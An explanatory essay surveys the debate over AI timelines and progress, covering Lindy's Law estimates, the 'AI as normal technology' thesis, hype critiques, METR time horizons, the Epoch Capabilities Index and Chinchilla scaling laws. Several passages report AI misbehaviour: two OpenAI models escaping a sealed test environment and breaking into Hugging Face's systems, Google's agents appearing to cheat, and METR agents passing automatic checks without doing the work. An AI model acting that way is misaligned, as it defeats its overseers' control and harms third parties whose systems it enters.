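Optimists reply that coding agents became useful in late 2025 without the missing pieces, so sceptics have been wrong about what those pieces are needed for. In early 2026 the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who had been sceptical of generative AI, learned that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved an open problem he had been working on for several weeks. He wrote that he would have to revise his opinions "one of these days" (quoted in Willison, 2026). An open problem has no published solution to copy, though the model may have combined known techniques.

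This is a strong reply to the claim that useful agents would have to wait for continual learning, but a weaker one to the claim that AGI will have to. In *Foom & Doom 1*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes gives a more demanding test, which is whether a system could write a business plan, found a company and bring it to $1 billion in yearly revenue with no human help. People do this with the same brain they use for everything else. If a language model could do it, the list of missing pieces would look irrelevant, whatever the model's design. Partial success, with people stepping in when the agent got stuck, would do little to settle the dispute.

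### How long a new paradigm would take

AGI may not be far off even if it needs a new paradigm. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander (2026) estimates the wait using Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something that has lasted t years will probably last about t more. The transformer was nine years old when he wrote, so the median wait for an advance of that size is nine years. For an advance as big as modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010, the median wait is sixteen years.

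The spread around the median matters more. In a standard form of the rule, the chance of waiting at least s more years after t years is t/(t + s). This gives a 25% chance that the advance comes within t/3 years, which is three years in the first case and about five in the second. Many people who think language models will be enough give similar dates. Alexander adds that a new method would take less than the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT, because most of that time went into scaling up, and the big computers now exist.

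The calculation is useful mainly as a reply to people who assume that needing a new paradigm means AGI is decades away. It is a weak forecast because it rests on two past events, and the next great advance may not be the one AGI requires. If AGI needed two advances, each with an independent 25% chance of arriving in the period, the chance of getting both would be about 6%. Alexander thinks the rule probably underestimates the pace of advances, since the field has far more researchers than it had in 2017 and AI itself will increasingly help them.

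He also argues that AI companies have little reason to take risks on new paradigms while scaling still works. If it stopped working, he expects they would try existing proposals, and progress would resume after some months of confusion. That would require one of those proposals to be good. Researchers have studied continual learning for decades, and JEPA dates from 2022. Perhaps neither has displaced language models because nobody has needed it to, in which case a few months might be enough, or perhaps these problems are hard. Byrnes, who expects AGI to come from a fairly simple idea that nobody has found, guesses that it will take 5 to 25 years. He concedes that valuable ideas rarely go undiscovered for long, but cites wheeled suitcases as an idea that took people surprisingly long to find.

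## The case that the claims are inflated or the effects will be slow

Alexander and Byrnes disagree about when AGI will arrive. Other critics think the date matters less than people suppose, either because society will take decades to adopt even very capable AI, or because companies exaggerate what they have built. These two views are independent, though both are often called AI scepticism. Someone who expects slow effects can accept every benchmark result, and a critic may distrust the companies but still fear that their products will do damage quickly.

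### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and his colleague Sayash Kapoor are the best-known defenders of the slow view. They wrote *AI Snake Oil* before publishing *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call AI normal because they think it resembles electricity and the internet, which transformed the economy over decades while people stayed in charge of them. In a July 2026 conference talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan repeated that he and Kapoor are not AI sceptics. Audrey Watters, a long-standing critic of education technology, rejects their label and called a November 2026 talk *Refusing "Normal Technology"*.

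Narayanan and Kapoor base their argument on four stages that lead from a new method to a changed economy. A better model advances only the first stage. In slides for the World Bank, Narayanan gives an example and a measure for each stage, and he and Kapoor explain the delays in their essays.

| Stage | Example | Main causes of delay | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models | Limited computing power; researchers crowding around popular ideas | Benchmarks |
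| Products | An AI code editor | Unreliable output; costly errors; knowledge nobody has written down | Studies of how much a product helps professionals |
| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Learning new habits and how to avoid the risks | Surveys of use |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Reorganising workplaces; changing laws and norms | Economic statistics |

Self-driving cars show how long it can take to turn a method into a product. Their developers used much the same loop as AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. In this loop, a better system gathers better experience, which improves the system again. AlphaZero needed only a few hours because losing a game does no harm, while cars took more than two decades because developers could expand each round of driving only as far as safety allowed.

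A tool for predicting sepsis shows why caution makes sense. Epic, which makes software for hospital records, sold the tool, which did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly detecting diagnoses that doctors had already made.

Much of what a good employee knows is also unwritten, so developers may have to repeat this loop in each industry, and sometimes in each firm. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore think people misapply Sutton's bitter lesson when they extend it from methods to products. They point out that social media feeds run on very general learning methods, but the products around them can still need about a million lines of code. That example is weaker now that AI writes most of the code at the leading AI companies, and unwritten knowledge looks like a more durable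 obstacle.

People can be slow to adopt a technology even when they already have access to it. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, from September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor write that hardly anyone was using reasoning models nearly a year after their release. Use rose dramatically when OpenAI built GPT-5 to switch to reasoning automatically. Habit had held the technology back, as their thesis predicts, but a design change removed much of the obstacle almost at once, which fits the thesis less well.

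The longest delays come from reorganisation. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station, electricity hardly showed up in productivity statistics. Factory owners gained a lot from electrification only after they had rebuilt their factories around production lines, given workers more autonomy and changed how they hired and trained them. Institutions can be even slower to change. Air traffic control still uses mid-20th-century technology, although the problems this causes are now obvious.

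### Why AGI would not be a turning point

In *AGI is not a milestone*, published in May 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor contrast AGI with the atomic bomb. The scientists of the Manhattan Project could see at once that the bomb worked, and its use soon changed world politics. Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect AGI to be recognised so immediately or to have such rapid effects. In 2018 OpenAI defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Narayanan and Kapoor object that this definition describes the state of the world, so no one can test in a laboratory whether a machine meets it. For example, an AI system can't do the whole job of a medical researcher unless society lets it run large experiments on people. On this view, people could recognise AGI only in retrospect, and a company's announcement that it had built AGI would give other businesses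 no reason to change their plans.

When OpenAI declared the AGI era in September 2026, people argued about which harness had produced the score. That dispute fits one part of this case, that the arrival of AGI would not be as unmistakable as an explosion.

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AGI would make human labour unnecessary. They argue that when machines take over a task, it becomes cheap, and people move to work that machines can't yet do. But this worked in the past partly because a loom or a spreadsheet could not learn the new jobs. An AI system that learned new occupations faster than people do would break the pattern. They note that how to make AI learn as it works is still an open research problem, so their argument about jobs may depend more on technical limits than they suggest.

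*Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites an interview in which Narayanan seems to foresee AI systems that could make most of a chief executive's big decisions. Few people would call that normal, but the dispute is partly about the word, and Narayanan and Kapoor concede that "AI as Technology" would ideally have been a better title.

### What would count against slow diffusion

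Interest in the essay surged after OpenAI's release of GPT-5 in August 2025 disappointed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor found this strange because they expect slow effects even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly, so neither a weak model nor a breakthrough would be evidence for or against their thesis.

New model releases can't refute Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis, so it has to be tested another way. They admit that many readers find the core of it "almost tautological", and hardly anyone denies that a company has to build a product before customers can use it. But this establishes only the order of events, not how long they take. Narayanan and Kapoor base their timescale of decades mainly on the history of earlier technologies, and it could be wrong. If AI took over most of the work in law or accounting within two or three years of becoming able to do it, that would be strong evidence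 against their timescale.

Fast change in software is weaker evidence against the view that AI's effects will be slow, because programmers build AI tools for themselves, can often check the output by running it, and rarely need a regulator's permission. In his July talk, Narayanan granted that AI was advancing very rapidly in software engineering and AI research. How fast it spreads elsewhere depends partly on how many other jobs resemble programming.

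Scott Alexander rejects this timescale in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply on the AI Futures Project's blog that disputes six theses, starting with slow diffusion. He also disputes Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI will not meaningfully outperform teams of trained people at forecasting events such as elections. (They predict the same for persuading people to act against their own interests.) They think that chance limits how well anyone can forecast, and that good human teams are already close to the limit. Alexander answers that there is no particular reason why evolution would have brought people anywhere near that limit. They reply that they mean people equipped with modern tools, and that extra computation helps much less in forecasting than in chess. Forecasting contests could settle this, although the prediction becomes less meaningful the more AI the human teams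 are allowed to use.

Some effects of AI do not depend on organisations adopting it. In a May 2026 essay on AI risk, Kapoor and Narayanan themselves point out that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for adoption. Two months later OpenAI disclosed that, during an internal security evaluation, two of its models had escaped a sealed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Narayanan and Kapoor had written in their 2025 guide that benefits and risks are realised when AI is deployed, not when it is developed. The break-in is a clear counterexample, though it has little bearing on how fast AI will change offices.

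The 2025 guide applied the thesis even to AI that improves its own capabilities. In July 2026, however, Narayanan called the framework correct "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", and gave recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly builds better AI, as an example of such a discontinuity. He still thinks no laboratory achievement will suddenly put everyone out of work.

### "AI" as a marketing term

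Critics of hype start with what companies claim today. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, objects to the term "artificial intelligence" itself. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), she traces the term to the funding proposal for a 1956 summer project at Dartmouth College. The organisers wanted a single label that would appeal to their funder and cover problems ranging from programming languages to artificial neurons. They also wanted to distance themselves from the neighbouring field of cybernetics.

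The label "AI" now covers programs that predict the shapes of proteins, match faces, recommend products and generate text. Bender argues that the shared name creates the illusion of one technology that can learn anything, when these are separate systems built for separate purposes. She also recalls that earlier enthusiasm for AI was followed by sharp cuts to research funding, after critical reports in the United States in 1966 and Britain in 1973.

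Bender's argument works for protein programs and face matchers, but much less well for frontier models. A single model, GPT-6 Astra, has played unfamiliar games, attempted Epoch AI's office tasks and helped with a proof about prime numbers. Her advice to name the specific technology is still useful, because success in one kind of AI is poor evidence about another.

David Karpf, who studies political communication at George Washington University, dates the confusion over the term "AI" to about 2022. Before then, he writes in *A few notes on the state of AI right now* (2026), people roughly followed an old saying that what computers can already do is machine learning and what they can't do yet is artificial intelligence. Now the term covers ordinary tools, frontier systems and fictional ones, which he thinks suits the industry. Karpf accepts that today's tools are real, but he calls the promised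 AI future "vaporware", meaning a product that a company advertises but doesn't deliver.

At the United Nations in September 2026, President Trump proposed renaming frontier AI "super intelligence" and said that whoever wins it wins. In *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, Amber Sinha, a contributing editor at Tech Policy Press, argues that such metaphors misdirect public concern and derail policy, as do warnings of rogue machine minds.

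In *Don't be fooled by this summer of AI hype*, a September 2026 article for MIT Technology Review, Bender and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru applied this critique to specific events. Over a few months, Anthropic had claimed that its Mythos model found software flaws better than most security experts, OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, and both companies had announced mathematical breakthroughs. According to Gebru and Bender, experts who examined these events found that the break-in was really a security failure and that the mathematics was less novel than it looked.

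They particularly dislike the phrase "rogue model" because it shifts a company's responsibility onto its product. They are right that the company is responsible, but poor security explains only why a break-in was possible, and a model still needs considerable skill to carry one out.

### What companies gain from large claims

Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that part of the value of AI companies may rest on promises of AGI, which would make it costly to admit that AGI is far off. A reputation for leading the field also attracts talented staff. The subtitle of Karpf's May 2025 essay on OpenAI's communications, listed in *The Future, Now and Then*, refers to "load-bearing relationships between futurity-vibes and finance". Gebru and Bender say journalists contribute to the hype by repeating the companies' humanlike descriptions of their software.

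These incentives explain why a company might exaggerate, but they would be just as strong if its claims were true. Critics therefore have to show that a particular claim was exaggerated. In *We are not 'in the singularity' with AI* (2026), Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney dispute Altman's remark about living in the singularity. They cite the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, whose 1993 account of the singularity required machine intelligence to exceed human intelligence and to improve itself too fast for people to predict or control. They argue that the model that broke into Hugging Face learned nothing from doing so, because its parameters were fixed. This rules out a model that rewrites itself while running, but AI systems might still do the research for their successors.

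### A claim that shrank

Google made a claim that was easier to check in May 2026, when it launched its Gemini 3.5 Flash model. It announced that a team of AI agents had built an entire operating system from a single prompt for about $900. Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues went through Google's account in *Did Google's AI agents really build an operating system for $916?*

Google disclosed halfway through its post that the single prompt had grown to "many thousands of lines". The agents had appeared to cheat in an earlier run, so the team added safeguards and ran the task again. Google wrote that the final run needed no human guidance or corrections, but it did not say what would have counted as either, or how many attempts came before it. Students often write toy operating systems and their code is easy to find online, so the agents could have copied it. Google acknowledged this problem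 but reported no check for copying. It did not release the prompt, the code or the logs, so nobody outside the company could check.

The experiment still supports a narrower claim. Kapoor and colleagues count it as further evidence that agents can work on some tasks for very long periods without getting stuck, and they credit Google for publishing the exact cost, $916.92. They warn against dismissing all such demonstrations as hype and want independent evaluators to run more of them.

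### A dismissal that aged badly

A critique of hype fails when outsiders test a company's claim and find the advance as large as the company said. Some critiques are hard to test. Karpf's remark about the AI future has no deadline, so a promised product that arrives in 2030 might or might not refute it. Cal Newport's *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?* addressed a promise with a date. The industry had said that digital employees would start arriving that year, and they did not. Newport urged readers to react to AI's present capabilities instead of predictions. That is sensible advice, but those capabilities need frequent checking, since coding agents had become useful only weeks before.

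Gebru and Bender's dismissal of the summer's mathematics became much less convincing within about two months. In November 2026 Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Nobody can say that this result is less novel than it looks, and nobody has to take Anthropic's word for it, because the proof is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

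Anyone who concluded from Gebru and Bender's article that AI mathematics was mostly marketing was badly wrong by the end of November, though the proof does not show that the two misjudged the earlier results. Their complaint about language is better supported, since a headline that credits only Claude leaves out Alpoge.

The companies' security claims gained outside support too. In December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that unreleased models had found weaknesses in cryptography now in use. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (The Record, 2026) reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed the discovery was new and valid. *AI #197* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also describes a joint statement by three US government bodies, including the National Security Agency, and a call from eight technology companies for a rapid move to newer encryption. Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding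 their methods, so the public can't check the work as it can check a proof in Lean, but the British agency that confirmed the discovery doesn't sell AI models.

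## Are capabilities really accelerating? How progress is measured

Outsiders can check individual results, such as a proof or a security flaw, but to tell whether AI is improving faster than it used to, they need a scale that can compare models released years apart. Researchers mostly use METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Both have risen faster since about 2024. Critics disagree about what the faster rise means, though few deny that the scores went up.

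### Why one benchmark is not enough

A saturated benchmark can't show how much better the next model is. A score of zero is just as hard to interpret, since it could come from a model close to its first right answer or from one far from it. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, therefore warns against taking a slowdown near 100% as proof that AI has stopped improving, or a doubled score as proof that its ability has doubled.

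Test makers introduce bias when they choose questions. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) notes that the creators of HellaSwag and Humanity's Last Exam tested questions on the best models of the day and kept the ones those models got wrong. Such a test makes AI look worse compared with people than an ordinary sample of questions would. The next models can then seem to leap ahead, partly because the test targets their predecessors' particular mistakes.

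Once someone posts a benchmark online, its answers can also end up in the pretraining data of later models, which may then recall them. METR keeps most of its tasks private for this reason, but a company can still train a model on thousands of similar problems.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's method scores a model with a length of time instead of a percentage. A model's 50% time horizon is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

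Kwa and colleagues first collected 170 tasks, each with an automatic scoring rule. Sixty-six were single steps that take a software developer between 1 and 30 seconds. Another 97, from software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning, ranged from a minute to around 30 hours. The last seven were machine-learning research projects of about eight hours each.

They then timed professionals with about five years' experience on average, who made more than 800 attempts totaling 2,529 hours. For each task, METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which is less distorted by one very slow attempt than an ordinary mean is.

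Next, METR runs each model as an agent on the same tasks, currently six times per task. Some agents find ways to pass the automatic check without doing the work, so software and staff look for signs of this, and human reviewers rescore the suspicious runs.

The last step is to fit a curve. A model usually succeeds less often as tasks get longer, and METR describes the decline with a logistic curve. If p is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person t minutes, then

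log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

The left side is the natural logarithm of the odds of success. The number α is higher for stronger models, and β measures how much the odds fall each time the task length doubles. At p = 50% the odds are even and the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β). At p = 80% the odds are four to one and the left side is about 1.39, so the 80% horizon is 2^((α − 1.39)/β).

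METR's figures for OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, as tdo (2025) noted at the time in *tdko's Shortform*. These two points are enough to fix the curve's two parameters. They give a β of about 0.56, so each doubling of task length cut GPT-5's odds of success by roughly 43%. The table shows the curve's predictions for tasks as long as some of METR's examples.

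| Human time | A task of that length | Predicted success for GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia | 98% |
| 9 minutes | Fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation | 90% |
| 56 minutes | Write a script that converts data, inferring the rules from examples | 67% |
| 8 hours | Make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster | 26% |

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a time horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long an agent can work alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A 50% horizon also doesn't mean that an agent has a 50% chance of success on every task. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Each task must also be a coherent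 whole, so solving a thousand one-hour maths problems counts as a thousand one-hour tasks rather than one thousand-hour task.

### From seven months to under four

In March 2025 the best models, such as Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of around 50 minutes, meaning they succeeded about half the time on tasks that take human experts that long. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or grown about 3.3-fold a year.

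The paper noted that growth might have sped up in 2024, though the evidence came from few models. By August 2025 the evidence was a little stronger. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. In January 2026 METR moved to a larger set of tasks and remeasured 14 of the models. Most of the new estimates fell within the earlier uncertainty ranges.

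By early 2026, METR's tasks had become too easy to measure the newest models precisely. METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the interval was so wide because only 19 software tasks took people more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. A fitted curve can't locate the task length at which a model fails half the time if the model seldom fails. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that any estimate above 16 hours was unreliable.

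METR published results on new, longer tasks on November 20, 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or increasing tenfold per year. Public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on the new tasks with checkable answers. On coding and optimisation tasks, they usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the human completion times behind these figures are less certain than in 2025, because most of those in the new set are estimates.

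A rough calculation gives much the same answer. Going from 50 minutes to 27 hours takes about five doublings, and the two reports are 20 months apart, so the horizon doubled about every four months. At the old seven-month rate, it would have reached only about six hours. The comparison mixes two sets of tasks, but a gap that large is hard to explain by the choice of tasks alone.

### How the ECI combines benchmarks

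The ECI uses ordinary benchmarks and has no stopwatch. It is built on item response theory, the statistics behind many school and intelligence tests, which estimates the ability of the people and the difficulty of the questions together. Lewis gives the formula:

score = σ(α(C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α measures how sharply the benchmark separates stronger models from weaker ones. The function σ is an S-shaped logistic curve that maps any number to a score between 0 and 1. On a benchmark with α = 1, a model that scores 88% is two units above the benchmark's difficulty and one that scores 27% is one unit below it, so the two models are three units apart.

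Two models can be compared even if they haven't taken the same tests. If an old model and a middling one share an easy benchmark, and the middling one shares a hard benchmark with a new model, the formula links all three, much as chess ratings link players who have never met. Epoch AI's software fits C, D and α to all the scores at once. This solves much of the saturation problem, since new benchmarks can replace old ones without breaking the series. The drawback is that the units are arbitrary. Epoch AI once gave GPT-5 a score of 2.7 and now gives it 150, only because it changed the scale.

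The ECI has climbed roughly twice as fast since early 2024 as it did before. Epoch AI looked for such a speed-up on several measures and found one on three of them, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards works best in these subjects, and the first reasoning models trained that way appeared in 2024. Epoch AI found no speed-up on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems that models attempt without outside tools, but it had only about a year of earlier data for that benchmark and could easily have missed one.

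Progress may have sped up again since then. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an uncertainty range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the reasoning. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could show a single jump at Mythos and otherwise unchanged progress. That reading no longer fits once the chart includes Anthropic's unreleased models.

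### Objections to the time horizon

Much of the criticism of METR's chart is that its tasks come with clear instructions and an automatic check, while most real work has neither. Kwa and colleagues tested how much this matters by scoring their longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as whether the environment changes while the agent works. Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on both. This is good evidence about moderately messy tasks, but METR's newer judgement-heavy tasks are a harder test. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from company data that horizons on everyday work inside OpenAI and Google are far shorter.

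METR has also found exponential growth in other fields, though the time horizons differ greatly between fields. Nathan Witkin, who criticized the chart in Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, doesn't accept this as independent support. In a follow-up for Transformer, he replied that the other benchmarks are similarly unrealistic, that many of their human completion times are guesses, and that the leading companies train heavily for all of them. The point about training is a fair reason to question what the agreement between benchmarks proves. If companies tune their models for every test in the comparison, results will improve on all of them whether or not ability elsewhere keeps up.

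Another complaint is that METR times contractors who are new to the code, while an employee may have worked on it for years. When METR had both groups fix issues in its own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the regular maintainers. At that ratio, a task that takes a contractor 27 hours would take a maintainer between 1.5 and 5.4 hours. The ratio comes from a small number of tasks at one organisation, but it suggests that a horizon of several days represents far less than several days of an experienced employee's work. METR itself says to think of the human in the comparison as a new hire or a freelancer. An error like this would shift the trend line without changing its slope, as long as the ratio is about the same for short and long tasks.

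A 50% success rate is also a low bar. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were about a fifth as long as 50% horizons but grew at a similar rate. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short. If GPT-5's curve held at that success rate, its 99% horizon would have been about half a minute.

The similar growth at 80% is weaker support than it seems, because the curve has only two parameters and can't fit its top and bottom separately. The 80% figure therefore depends partly on the 50% one. METR acknowledged in January 2026 that a model's 80% horizon could fall because the model got better at very hard tasks. Moss (2026) argues in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* that the published 80% horizons are wrong by about a factor of ten.

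The shortage of long tasks was the most damaging problem for most of 2026. As the old set ran short of tasks hard enough for new models, small decisions in the analysis affected the estimates more. METR reported in March that correcting one modelling mistake had cut the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20%, with smaller changes for older models. The November tasks extend the range, but if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, even a set whose hardest tasks are four times as long as the current horizon would last only about seven months.

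Cotra, who works at METR, suspects that the idea of a time horizon may stop making sense for very long tasks. Several people can't usefully split up the debugging of one failing test, because each step depends on the last. A month-long project can be split fairly well, and a project of several years nearly always should be. If most long projects are bundles of shorter tasks, an agent that reliably handled 80-hour tasks could keep making progress on a project of any size. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, since people benefit from understanding the whole project they are working on. But it might work for a surprisingly large class of software, and then the difference between a horizon of one month and one of a year would matter much less than the difference between a minute and an hour.

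### How much the errors matter

On November 29, 2026, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) quantified several of these worries in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. The analysis started from the fact that METR treats each human time as exactly known, though often it isn't. A time may rest on only a few attempts, and if nobody succeeded, METR has to use an estimate.

Allowing for this uncertainty widened the confidence intervals around the horizons by 14%. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, because the times of those who succeed understate the difficulty of a task that many professionals fail. The largest change, a factor of 2.3 in either direction, came from assuming that METR's people were all faster or all slower than typical, by about as much as individuals differ from each other. A reported ten hours might then really be 4 or 23.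 The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version.

The trend is so steep that even a large error in the level shifts the dates only slightly. A 2.3-fold error is 1.2 doublings, or a little over four months at the current pace.

ErnestScribbler could not test one bias that might change the doubling time. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people, an ordinary professional would need longer than the recorded times for those tasks. Horizons would then be growing faster than the chart shows. The data to settle this exist, and ErnestScribbler has asked METR for them.

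### The problem of equal units

Lewis raises a more basic objection that better data would not remove. Saying that progress is accelerating requires a scale whose steps are all the same size, like the degrees on a thermometer, and no measure of AI capability has equal steps.

Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours, and Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours two and a half months later. That gain of about seven hours was larger than all previous AI progress on this measure, but it amounted to only about 1.3 doublings, which is fast but not extraordinary. METR's chart can therefore seem to shoot upwards while the ECI climbs fairly steadily, largely because they use different scales.

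The ECI gets its units from the S-shaped curve in its formula. Epoch AI assumes that every benchmark follows this curve once it is shifted and stretched to fit. Under that assumption, going from 22% to 37% always takes as much added capability as going from 88% to 95%. Other curves fit the data about as well and would give slightly different steps. Lewis also points out that test makers design benchmarks around the models available at the time. If new benchmarks in 2024 happened to separate models more finely than the formula allowed for, the index could have risen faster even if AI progress had not sped up. Similar distortions could affect the time horizon, in which case the two measures would agree because they share a flaw.

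In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed the results of 26 models on METR's earlier set of 228 tasks and estimated from the data how difficulty rises with the time a task takes humans. Difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes, so a jump from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than one from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold. Nguyen and Fithian also see no reason why the relationship should stay regular for longer tasks.

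They also estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it into minutes. After rescaling, these estimates matched METR's published horizons almost exactly. So the flat stretch has barely distorted the shape of METR's curve, though the minutes on its axis are inaccurate in places. The match also fits Lewis's suspicion that the time horizon is close to a total test score expressed in minutes.

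The speed-up in 2024 was probably real. It appeared in programming and mathematics just as companies adopted a training method that suits those subjects, and that method is a more plausible explanation than a measurement flaw that happened to distort several scales at once. Ability in other areas may have kept improving at its old pace. Lewis is right, though, that nobody can say AI has become twice as intelligent, or that its intelligence is growing twice as fast.

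### What acceleration can mean, and how to test for it

In everyday speech, acceleration might only mean that each year adds more than the last, which is true of any exponential growth, including a steady seven-month doubling. The more interesting claim is that the doubling time itself has become shorter. The evidence for this is strong for software tasks with checkable answers, where the doubling time fell from about seven months to about four, and the known errors in the data are too small to reverse that finding. It is less clear whether the doubling time will keep falling. Moss found that four different growth curves fitted METR's earlier data about equally well but gave very different forecasts.

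A better test would use secret tasks, fixed before the tested models existed, and include plenty of work that companies don't train for. The same group of people would attempt both the easy and the hard tasks, and some of them would already know the code. METR or another evaluator would then run old and new models on all the tasks, and date each model by when its developer finished training it rather than by its public release. The acceleration would be general if the doubling time shortened as much on the neglected tasks as on coding. If it shortened only on coding and mathematics, the cause would be targeted training, and forecasts for other kinds of work should use the slower rate.

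This would be expensive, because having two people attempt each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would use 3,200 hours of specialists' time, and the tasks might become too easy for the models within months. It would also leave the problem of units unsolved. One alternative is to measure something that already has units, such as the date on which an agent first does a named job to an employer's usual standard for less than a person would cost. A list of a few hundred such jobs, fixed in advance, would show whether AI was crossing them off faster each year. The results would still depend on which jobs were listed, but an employer could check them without knowing any statistics.

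## What drives progress, and can it continue?

Whether the faster trend since 2024 will last depends on what caused it. Companies have trained larger models, found methods that need less computation, added reinforcement learning and let models reason for longer before answering. Each of these could reach its own limit. Researchers understand the effect of size best, because they have a formula for it.

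### A formula for a model's error

A model's loss in pretraining is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, averaged over a large amount of text. A loss of zero would mean perfect prediction, which is impossible because what people write next is partly unpredictable.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters and fitted this formula to their losses:

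L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have. A/N^α is the extra loss from having only N parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on only D tokens. A and B set the size of these extra losses, and α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. The published fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

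Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND operations, so a developer with a fixed amount of computation has to choose between a bigger model and more data. In 2020, lead author Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, and his colleagues published a scaling law that favoured bigger models. With ten times the computation, they recommended training a model 5.5 times as large on only 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues later found that model size and data should grow at the same rate. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It clearly outperformed Gopher, a model four times its size trained with the same computation on much less data.

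For Chinchilla, the formula gives a loss of 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94. Multiplying both the parameters and the tokens by ten takes 100 times the computation and lowers the predicted loss to about 1.81.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found that the constants in Hoffmann's formula were wrong. They recovered about 240 of the original results from the colours of the dots in a published chart and refitted the formula. One of Hoffmann's co-authors confirmed that the original fitting program had stopped too early because it averaged the errors instead of adding them. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 had also inflated the data term by roughly 13%.

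| Constants | Parameters | Tokens | E | Model-size term | Data term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.69 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| Published | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.69 | 0.038 | 0.086 | 1.81 |
| Corrected | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.82 | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.97 |
| Corrected | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.82 | 0.037 | 0.032 | 1.89 |

With the corrected constants, 100 times the computation lowers the loss by 0.09 instead of 0.12, though with either set it removes about half of the reducible loss above E. The correction also strengthened the practical advice to train on about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio used for Chinchilla itself, because the corrected constants imply that ratio while the published ones implied about 70. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows that the ratio stays nearly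 constant as computation budgets grow because the exponents α and β are almost equal.

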